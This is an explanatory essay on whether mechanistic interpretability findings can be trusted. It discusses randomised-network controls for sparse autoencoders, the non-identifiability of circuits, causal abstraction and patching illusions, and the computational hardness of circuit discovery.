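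Their explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so changing the dataset changes the pattern. The samples are small, and the result doesn't rule out directions with a stable meaning. But researchers need several datasets, and some random directions for comparison, to know when they have found one.

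### Sparse autoencoders on randomised transformers

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to find better units than neurons. Researchers usually have a language model write an explanation of each feature, then test whether a language model can use the explanation to predict where the feature is active. In one version of the test, the model is given passages with certain words marked and labels each marking as right or wrong. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

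Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score distinguishes a trained network from a randomised one. They used the Pythia family of language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with a copy from before training, a copy with every weight randomised, and a copy that kept only the trained representations of words. As a control, they also used a version in which a word got fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so that even the word's identity was lost.

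They trained separate autoencoders on layers of each version, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one.

For example, one feature in a fully randomised model was active on the word "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". It followed the word whether or not the text was about religion. A language model can describe such a feature well enough to predict where it will be active, so the feature gets a good score.

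There is also some mathematics behind it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of properties, most of them zero, and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies by W gives

Wx = (WD)z

This is a combination of the same few properties in new directions, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to strengthen it. They did not determine how much each effect contributes in language models.

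Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders have found something learned, not that they find nothing in trained models. A different measurement did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, and some of these features still had good explanations. In the randomised models, features mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge earlier work with different results. One team found that the scores did distinguish trained from random transformers with a single layer, and another found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing models than from random ones.

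### Testing the tool without an answer key

Researchers can randomise the autoencoder as well as the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These partly trained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

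The result is uncomfortable, but the crippled autoencoders were not completely random, because some parts of each could still learn. One version let each feature's direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. This allowed a direction made up of 0.8 times the starting direction and 0.6 times any direction at right angles to it, so a feature could move a long way towards something meaningful.

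Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so researchers cannot check an explanation against them. They instead judge whether the explanation seems sensible, or rely on scores that might not measure what they care about. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so the true features were known. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%, and it found almost all the features when every feature was equally common. Good reconstruction was therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found the right features. Real networks may not store information in the way the experiment assumes,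 so the results may not apply to them.

### Choosing a fair control

A control can be too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) compared networks trained to solve equations from physics with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A result counted only if it exceeded 95% of the results from these comparison networks. A common alternative is to shuffle the values of the quantity the researcher is looking for, but every quantity in this study passed that test easily. Physical quantities like these vary smoothly across space and time, and shuffling destroys the smoothness. Untrained networks also produce smooth functions, so they are a stricter control.

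Different controls also rule out different explanations. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) uses two in the same experiment on how language models explain their own answers. The first repeats the whole fitting procedure with shuffled answer options, which tests whether the procedure alone can produce the effect. The second uses a random direction with the same statistical profile as the model's real activations, which tests whether any typical direction would work as well. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026), which tested 141 hypotheses, describes the choice of control as one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest check compares each result with whichever control is hardest to beat, to guard against a researcher trying several controls and reporting only the one that makes the result look best.

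### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues think that people lump together different problems when they call interpretability results fragile. They distinguish four.

Estimation error means that the result depends on chance. Examples are the 30 false hits among 600 tests and a circuit that changes with the random seed. Larger samples, repeated runs and corrections for multiple tests deal with this.

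Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a researcher explains the toy spam filter by giving links and known senders one fixed weight each, no choice of weights will fit well, because an extra link matters when the sender is unknown but often doesn't when the sender is known. Neither a correction nor a randomised network fixes this. The researcher has to report how badly the best explanation fits and may need to allow a more complicated kind.

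Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the neuron that might respond to doctors or to men. Méloux and colleagues regard this as the deepest of the four problems. Collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish between the explanations.

The last problem is that researchers sometimes claim something other than what they measured. For example, they might measure how well a probe can read sentiment, then report that the network computes sentiment. Tests on randomised networks expose many such cases, but researchers need an intervention, such as activation patching, to find out whether a trained network uses what a probe can read.

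Causal methods, which intervene on a network, can also produce convincing explanations when the network has learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues cite a proof that existing intervention-based methods for matching a network to a proposed algorithm can in general find a match even in a random network. Causal methods therefore need randomised controls as much as probes do.

### Claims that could turn out false

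In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) blamed many of the field's mistakes on claims that no result could contradict. They thought researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and advised them to be most sceptical of the explanations that felt most intuitive.

They illustrate the remedy by improving one hypothesis in steps. The first version is that neurons selective for particular features are the "foundation" of how a network works, which can't be refuted because the meaning of "foundation" is unclear. The second version predicts that such neurons exist. This could be false, but it is a weak claim because it doesn't specify how many to expect by chance. Bolukbasi and colleagues' random directions show how easily such a prediction can succeed. The third version predicts that disabling the selective neurons will reduce the network's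 accuracy.

The strongest explanations make specific predictions. If the network depends on neurons that respond selectively to curves, disabling them should reduce its accuracy on round objects, and disabling more selective neurons should reduce it more. If the network instead depends on patterns spread over many neurons, removing those patterns should do more damage than disabling single neurons. Either result would count against one of the two explanations.

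Finding a selective neuron is a poor substitute for such a test. Leavitt and Morcos describe a team that found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text. Another team later disabled the neuron and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

Lee and colleagues also want interpretability claims to be falsifiable. They give causal and mechanistic work some credit for this but find three common weaknesses. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one, and different features may appear to control the same behaviour. They also describe a feature for refusing requests that was found using chat conversations and did not carry over to ordinary web text.

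Of the method families that Lee and colleagues rate, concept bottleneck models come close to what they want. Designers force these networks to base their answers on concepts chosen by experts, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. An expert who sees a wrong concept can correct it and check whether the diagnosis improves, and in one study the corrections helped significantly. Lee and colleagues therefore rate the models as falsifiable, but give them a "maybe" for reproducibility and a fail for prediction. The concepts also have to be chosen in advance and rarely transfer to another task, so the approach has limited use for finding out what an existing language model has learned.

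A sound claim must be falsifiable, but that isn't enough. "A probe will predict sentiment with more than 60% accuracy" is falsifiable, but it might well be true of a randomised network too. A useful prediction would probably be false for a network without the supposed mechanism.

### Whether better methods would be enough

Defenders of the field can reply that other sciences have had the same trouble and recovered. Brain imaging continued after the salmon study. Psychologists discovered in the 2010s that many of their published findings could not be repeated, and responded with larger samples and preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. On this view, dead salmons are a sign that interpretability is a young science in need of reform.

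Interpretability researchers are in some ways better placed to reform than neuroscientists were. They can record every activation, repeat any experiment exactly, and make as many randomised copies of a network as they like. Méloux and colleagues point out that most methods don't require retraining the network under study, and that several useful controls take no more computation than running it once. They ask researchers to state what they are trying to explain, report how uncertain the result is, and test it against suitable randomised networks. They exempt exploratory work because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses, which is reasonable as long as nobody later presents those hypotheses as findings.

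But the history of brain imaging is less reassuring than the reply implies. Researchers could apply a known solution to the salmon's problem at once, and the active voxels disappeared on reanalysis, but other problems remained. Science News' *Trawling the brain* quotes the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher as saying that many published findings in her field "are unlikely to replicate". According to Méloux and colleagues, later work found that some widely used statistical procedures also produced too many false positives. In 2020, research groups that had analysed the same brain scans to answer the same question reported different results.

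Another reply is that each failure is specific to one method, and that better methods will replace the bad ones. This is partly true, since plain gradients passed a test that Guided Backpropagation failed. Méloux and colleagues answer that many of the proposed improvements, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are standard statistical remedies that researchers keep rediscovering one method at a time. Applying them to every method from the start would be more efficient.

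Such reforms can remove most false discoveries due to chance, and many that come from crediting a network with information that was already in its input. But they can't guarantee that only one explanation will fit the evidence. A circuit may outperform every randomised network, remain significant after every correction and predict the effects of new interventions, while a second circuit made of different components does equally well.

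## Different explanations that fit the same network equally well

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions allow only one value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mechanistic interpretability. It calls an explanation of a network identifiable if no rival meets the same standards. A rival is an explanation of the same behaviour, simplified in the same way, that proposes a different algorithm or puts the same algorithm in a different part of the network. An explanation of a network's neurons and a rougher explanation of its layers can therefore both be right without being rivals.

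*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why competing explanations can fit the same network equally well. The first is underspecification, which means that the data are too limited to distinguish between explanations. For example, if every doctor in the training data is a man, a feature that tracks doctors may be hard to tell apart from one that tracks men. This mainly affects methods that look for patterns in recorded data, such as probes and SAEs. The second is overdetermination, which means that the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. This mainly affects causal methods, because when a researcher disables one pathway, another may produce the behaviour instead.

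### Two neurons with the same job

Suppose a spam filter flags every email from a stranger. The input X is 1 for a stranger and 0 for a known sender. Two neurons, C and D, both copy X, and the filter flags the email if either of them is 1:

C = X, D = X, flag = C or D

If a researcher switches off C, the filter works as before because D is still there. Switching off only D makes no difference either, so neither neuron seems to matter. But each neuron can also do the whole job without the other, so each looks like a complete explanation.

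Activation patching gives the same conflict. In "noising", the researcher runs the filter on a stranger's email and copies in C = 0 from a friend's. D is still 1, so the filter still flags the email and C seems irrelevant. In "denoising", the researcher runs the filter on the friend's email and copies in C = 1 from the stranger's. The filter now flags the friend's email, so C seems crucial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this as the general pattern for parallel pathways, and notes that the results are reversed when a network needs all of its components at once. Both tests are sound, but they give different answers here because noising shows whether a component is necessary, denoising shows whether it is sufficient, and a redundant component can be sufficient without being necessary.

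Language models have redundancy too. When researchers disable important attention heads, backup heads often compensate by contributing more.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many competing explanations could fit a real trained network, so they chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and output 1 if either is true.

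The network had two hidden layers of three neurons. The researchers listed its possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to assign every neuron in each circuit a logical role, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. On average, 535.8 complete sets of roles fitted each circuit, for a total of about 45,500 interpretations. That total is an undercount, because they considered only roles played by single neurons.

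They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, which gives some hope for language models, since their components serve many tasks. But the decline stopped being significant after four functions.

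In a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

The totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a component that doesn't affect the output turns one valid circuit into another. Many of the 45,500 interpretations may differ only in unimportant ways. But two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly, which is a problem however one counts the interpretations.

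### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves mathematically that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, assuming that the contributions of a network's connections roughly add up. Suppose five connections contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points towards the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total is above 4. The first connection is enough by itself, and so is the second with the fifth, or the third with the fourth. These three circuits share no connections. As a network grows, the number of possible combinations rises so fast that such coincidences are inevitable.

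The proof shows that reproducing the model's answer is weak evidence that a circuit is the mechanism. The model may not have many separate mechanisms for one task, because some of these circuits might reproduce its answer only by arithmetic coincidence.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in real models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Alternative circuits would be harmless if they performed the same computation, and some researchers have found cases where they did. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that different defensible analysis choices produced different circuits, and that these were not functionally interchangeable.

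### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit shows which components matter but not what they compute. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that covers both. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation between them under which changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

In the task called indirect object identification, a network should complete a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task records in one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, a researcher runs the algorithm on a second sentence, in which the giver is named first, and copies the variable's value into the run on the mango sentence. This changes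 the algorithm's answer to "Kristi". The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the network and checks whether it also answers "Kristi". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

It is hard to decide what in the network corresponds to the variable, because it is rarely a single neuron. Researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the variable. They swap those numbers and convert the list back into activations. A popular technique, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map to make the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible. The map is usually little more than a rotation, because many researchers think networks represent things as directions in the space of their activations. But the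 definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be this simple.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that causal abstraction is trivial without such a restriction, because for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map matches the two perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that for each possible output, every layer can take on some set of activations that leads to it.

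Under these assumptions, a layer's activations uniquely identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the algorithm's variable from them and store the result among the new numbers. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires, so the map, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, of which only the two largest had learned the indirect-object task. When the map was a neural network, it reached perfect accuracy on randomised networks of every size. They also studied a small network that compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the algorithm's variables were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, which seems to show where the network does its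 computation, but this difference disappeared with a more flexible map.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn one that works on new examples. The indirect-object map did badly on test sentences with names that were not in the training sentences, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard. Rotations also gave more sensible results than flexible maps, since their accuracy rose roughly with the model's ability to do the task. But their accuracy sometimes exceeded the model's, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

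Researchers therefore face the dilemma in the paper's title. If they allow only rotations, they may miss information that the network stores in some other way, as there is good evidence networks sometimes do, but if they allow any map, they can confirm any algorithm. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about how complex a probe should be, and never settled it.

### A patch that woke up an unused pathway

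Rotations can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied what happens when a researcher patches a single direction instead of a whole component. If h is the list of activations in the current run and v is a direction of length one, the patched activations are

h + (p′ − p)v

where p is how far h extends along v, and p′ is the same quantity in the other run.

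They illustrate the danger with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input. For an input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but is disconnected, because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero.

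Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along a direction that points equally towards the first two units, v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The activations have a component along v of 5/√2 in the other run and 1/√2 in the current run. The difference, 4/√2, comes entirely from the disconnected first unit. Multiplying v by this difference gives (2, 2, 0), and adding that to the current activations (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

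This is exactly the output for input 5, but the researcher only seems to have found where the network stores its input. The patch took a difference from a unit that can't affect the output and wrote it into a unit that is normally inactive. The third unit, which normally stores the input, hasn't changed.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in the language model GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that earlier research had judged unimportant for the task. Patching this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that provably can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. They also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

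DAS also clearly succeeded in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. There it found a direction that reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it. Removing the part of the direction that was irrelevant to the heads doing the task lowered the reduction to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream and confirming any result with other experiments.

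### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that good explanations would also fail Makelov and colleagues' test. In the toy network, the third unit is obviously the right answer, but removing the part of its direction that can't affect the output and patching along the rest leaves only 20% of the effect.

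The 20% depends on whether one rescales what remains of the direction to length one. What remains is shorter than the original direction, so its effect is weaker. Rescaling it restores the full effect, and the third unit then passes the test, but so does the illusory direction. This happens because the toy network has only one output, so only one direction can affect it, and what remains of any other direction always points that way. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate good from bad directions in this network, but that doesn't discredit the test in GPT-2, where hundreds of directions matter.

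Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A large percentage change in the model's preference can also be trivial. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so three that each removed half of the preference would be enough to change the answer. In a factual recall experiment, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only have learned to return one answer.

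The two sides disagree partly about what an explanation is for. Wu and colleagues say that these effects are "simply facts about how networks work", and would find a dormant pathway interesting if someone showed that it existed. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the network does when nobody interferes with it. The MLP direction fails by that standard, which is also the standard for a faithful explanation, even if patching the direction has a real effect. The two sides agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues got similar results. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of the original paper.

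### Fewer explanations or better questions

One remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by preferring the smallest circuit that works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends such restrictions for underspecification, and they help with this problem. Limiting alignment maps to rotations, for instance, rules out maps that perform the explanation's computation themselves instead of locating it in the network.

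Restricting which explanations are allowed doesn't solve overdetermination. In the filter with two redundant neurons, three circuits reproduce every decision: C alone, D alone, and both together. A preference for small circuits leaves C alone and D alone, and no impartial rule can choose between them because the neurons are mirror images. Worse, the preference rules out the only circuit that describes the whole mechanism. Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable in general.

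Richer interventions work better on this example. If a researcher forces C to be 1 while the filter is reading an email from a friend, the filter flags the email. This refutes the claim that D is the whole circuit, which predicts no change. Forcing D to be 1 likewise refutes the claim that C is the whole circuit. Only the circuit with both neurons predicts every result correctly. Adding questions can never increase the number of explanations that answer them all correctly.

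But whoever designed this test already knew about both neurons. In a large network, a backup pathway may be active only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know which intervention would expose it. The interchange interventions in the XOR study were already quite demanding, yet 159 matches passed them. When several explanations still fit, it is more honest to report all of them ("either neuron is enough") than only the one the method happened to produce.

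Others have tried to make circuits more stable. One standard method finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that the circuit will stay the same under limited changes to the dataset. This addresses a real weakness, but a stable answer may not be the only good one, since a method that always chose C over D would be stable even if both fit equally well.

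### Disclosing the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu propose that interpretability researchers state the assumptions under which their data would support a causal claim, as economists normally do. Researchers would say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions in a separate section, test at least one of them or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

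One assumption of activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, but it did in Makelov and colleagues' example. Lin and Liu summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification", since a large patching effect could come from the dormant pathway and so doesn't test the assumption.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a dedicated section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three others did so in part. The two that did not were both about how methods fail. The sample is small, Lin and Liu chose it themselves, and one person did the coding. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had a dedicated section, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles, which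 could hardly have revealed one.

The proposal is sensible, would take little effort, and applies only to papers that make causal claims. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the new sections could become boilerplate. Authors also can't disclose assumptions they haven't thought of. The team that first described GPT-2's indirect-object circuit might not have thought to mention dormant pathways before Makelov and colleagues showed why they matter. Disclosure doesn't rule out any rival explanation, but it helps readers see where to look for one.

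### If it works, does it matter whether it is unique?

Pragmatists question whether an explanation needs to be unique. On their view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, and two that do this equally well are equally good. Physicists accept something similar in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues take the pragmatist position seriously, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely adopts it.

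The comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations agree about every case that matters, and researchers usually know only that they agree about the cases they have tested. Suppose C is 1 when the sender isn't in the address book, and D is 1 when the user has never replied to the sender. In the test emails, every stranger meets both conditions and every known sender meets neither, so C alone and D alone each predict the filter's decisions perfectly. Then a new colleague sends an email. The user has saved the colleague's address but never replied to them, so C is 0 and D is 1, and the filter flags the email. Someone who had accepted C as the explanation would have expected it to get through.

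If both neurons copy the same input, no email can distinguish the two explanations, and either one works for predicting what the filter will do. But neither is adequate for controlling it. An engineer who believes that C is the whole mechanism might disable it to stop the filter from flagging strangers, and the filter would still flag them because of D.

A pragmatist therefore has to test explanations on inputs and interventions where rival explanations predict different results, which requires some idea of what the rivals are. Méloux and colleagues could list them because their XOR network had only six hidden neurons. In a language model, researchers may not learn that a rival exists until the explanation they chose makes a wrong prediction.

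## Whether large networks are too complex to explain

Language models are far larger than the XOR network, and some critics think their size alone makes them impossible to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give the best-known version of this argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*.

Hendrycks and Hiscott start from the idea that modern networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections and the whole behaves in ways that no single part does. Scientists who study such systems rarely begin with the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and few psychologists explain a person's actions by adding up what each neuron contributed. People can't fully explain their own decisions either. A driver who chooses one of two similar parking spaces will often struggle to say why. They conclude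 that the idea that a network reasons in steps a person could grasp is only an assumption.

Sceptics also argue that a large network cannot be condensed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If anyone could condense the weights that far, engineers could presumably build a much smaller model that did the same job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018 about software that recognises pedestrians. He said that if simple rules were enough, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

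A short explanation of a model has to leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to leave out the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and risks often arise in those situations. An explanation of the model's ordinary behaviour could therefore be least reliable in the cases that matter most for safety. In their essay, published by AI Frontiers, they also cite a decade of disappointing results and recommend that the field scale down mechanistic work and plan on the assumption that this work will fail.

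Biology gives researchers a good reason to look for particular mechanisms in a network, but little reason to expect a complete account of it. Potts takes biology as a reason for ambition, and biologists do study the smallest parts of living things. They can trace sickle-cell disease to a change in one amino acid in one protein, although nobody has a complete account of the human body. But knowing how a disease works doesn't let doctors predict every side effect of a treatment, so they still run trials.

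### Starting from the top

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which takes patterns of activity across many neurons as its basic unit and doesn't try to explain how individual neurons produce them. A researcher might run a model on honest and dishonest statements, average the activations for each kind, and subtract the dishonest average from the honest one. Adding the result to the activations in later runs may make the model more honest.

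The toy spam filter shows how this differs from analysing neurons. The stranger's email gave the activations (3, 0) and the friend's gave (1, 1), so the difference is (2, −1). Adding this to the friend's activations turns them into (3, 0), and the spam score rises from 1 to 6. Someone analysing the filter neuron by neuron would first work out what A and B do and then trace how each affects the score, whereas the top-down method changes the score without either step.

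Hendrycks and Hiscott report that such methods have made models more honest, removed dangerous knowledge and improved resistance to attacks. They add that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour little, which suggests that how the parts are organised matters more than any single part. *Interpretability through two lenses* similarly recommends looking for "emergent simplicities", as physicists do, alongside the usual dissection of components.

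The worry about edge cases applies to this approach too. A single direction for honesty simplifies a model much more drastically than a circuit diagram does, and it may work on the researcher's examples but fail on unusual ones. Temperature and pressure are good summaries of a gas because the details of its molecules average out. Researchers have to test whether the details of a network also average out. A direction that reliably changes behaviour is useful, but it may explain very little about how the model works.

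### What a short explanation can cover

A rough calculation supports the premise about length. If a model knows the birth dates of 100,000 people born in the past eighty years, each date takes about two bytes to record, and the full list takes about 200 kilobytes. A paragraph holds about one kilobyte, so it couldn't tell a reader how the model will answer every question about birthdays, let alone every question.

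A description can be short and complete without being useful, though. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned board games by playing against itself, without any examples from people. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that the finished network can in principle be specified by a random seed and a short program that needs only the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. This description doesn't help anyone understand how AlphaZero chooses a move. The premise should therefore be that there is no short, complete description that a person can use.

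A short answer to a single question is another matter. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks, some of which learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers, so it only has to pick the smaller one. Its choice depends on whether

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

is positive or negative. Here x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers, and the positive multipliers a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the possible inputs. In four of the regions the multipliers always give the right answer. In the other two they would have to be equal for the network to be perfect, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. Some geometry shows that this happens in about one list in

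2π × 2,048 ≈ 13,000

which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. This explanation covers the edge cases, and it came from the weights instead of from thousands of tests.

ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights that does the same task for lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking one region at a time no longer works, because the number of regions grows exponentially as a network gets deeper, and the explanation would soon be longer than the list of weights. ARC did find short, true descriptions of five of the network's 16 neurons. One of them holds roughly the largest number so far excluding the most recent, or zero if none of those numbers is positive. Most of the other neurons have denser connections, and ARC cannot yet turn what it knows into a good estimate of how often the network is right.

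If even a few hundred weights can be too complex to explain fully, Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that nobody will write a complete explanation of a language model. But the description of that one neuron is still true, even though most of the network remains unexplained. Researchers disagree about whether neurons in large language models are as easy to describe.

Even a short answer is available only if someone thinks to ask the question. For safety, the question is often whether any input would make a model do something terrible. The answer is yes or no, but finding it could take more work than anyone can do.

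### How hard it is to find a circuit

Computational complexity theory studies how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, applied it to the search for circuits. Their basic problem is to decide, given an MLP, one input and a number u, whether the network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output on that input when the rest of the network is deleted.

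The obvious way to find a circuit, testing every set of neurons, is impractical even for a small network. Each neuron is either in the circuit or out of it, so a network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years, and each extra neuron would double the time.

Theorists call a problem tractable if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the circuit problem is NP-hard, so it has no such method unless P = NP, which very few computer scientists believe. "Intractable" therefore means that any method guaranteed to give the right answer will take far too long on some large networks, not that nobody can ever find the circuit.

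The proof turns a famous hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose someone wants to know whether a crowd contains k people who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues show how to build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. It has a working circuit of

k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2

neurons exactly when the crowd contains such a group. For a group of four, that is 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find these groups, and decades of work on that problem suggest there isn't one.

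Under the same kind of assumption, no tractable method can guarantee even an approximate answer, meaning a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The proofs already assume that the researcher can see every weight and delete any neuron, so full access to the network doesn't remove the difficulty. This weakens the argument that such access makes networks easier to understand than brains, because there may be too many experiments to do, even though each one is easy.

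A year later, the same researchers examined many other kinds of circuit in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). They showed that finding a circuit is harder still if it has to match the network on every possible input. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but there is no comparably quick check for all inputs. This matters because a claim that a model will never do something covers every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data often fail elsewhere.

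Slightly weaker demands can make the problem easy. For example, a researcher can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit still gives the original output and contains at least one necessary neuron, though it may also contain many that don't matter. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. They think a popular automated method, which removes components whose loss has little effect, gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding such circuits.

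All these hardness results are about the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every network, including networks designed to encode a hard puzzle. Trained networks might be easier. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions, is also NP-hard, but existing programs solve many large examples from real applications. Researchers can translate the one-input circuit problem into satisfiability, so these programs might help with it too.

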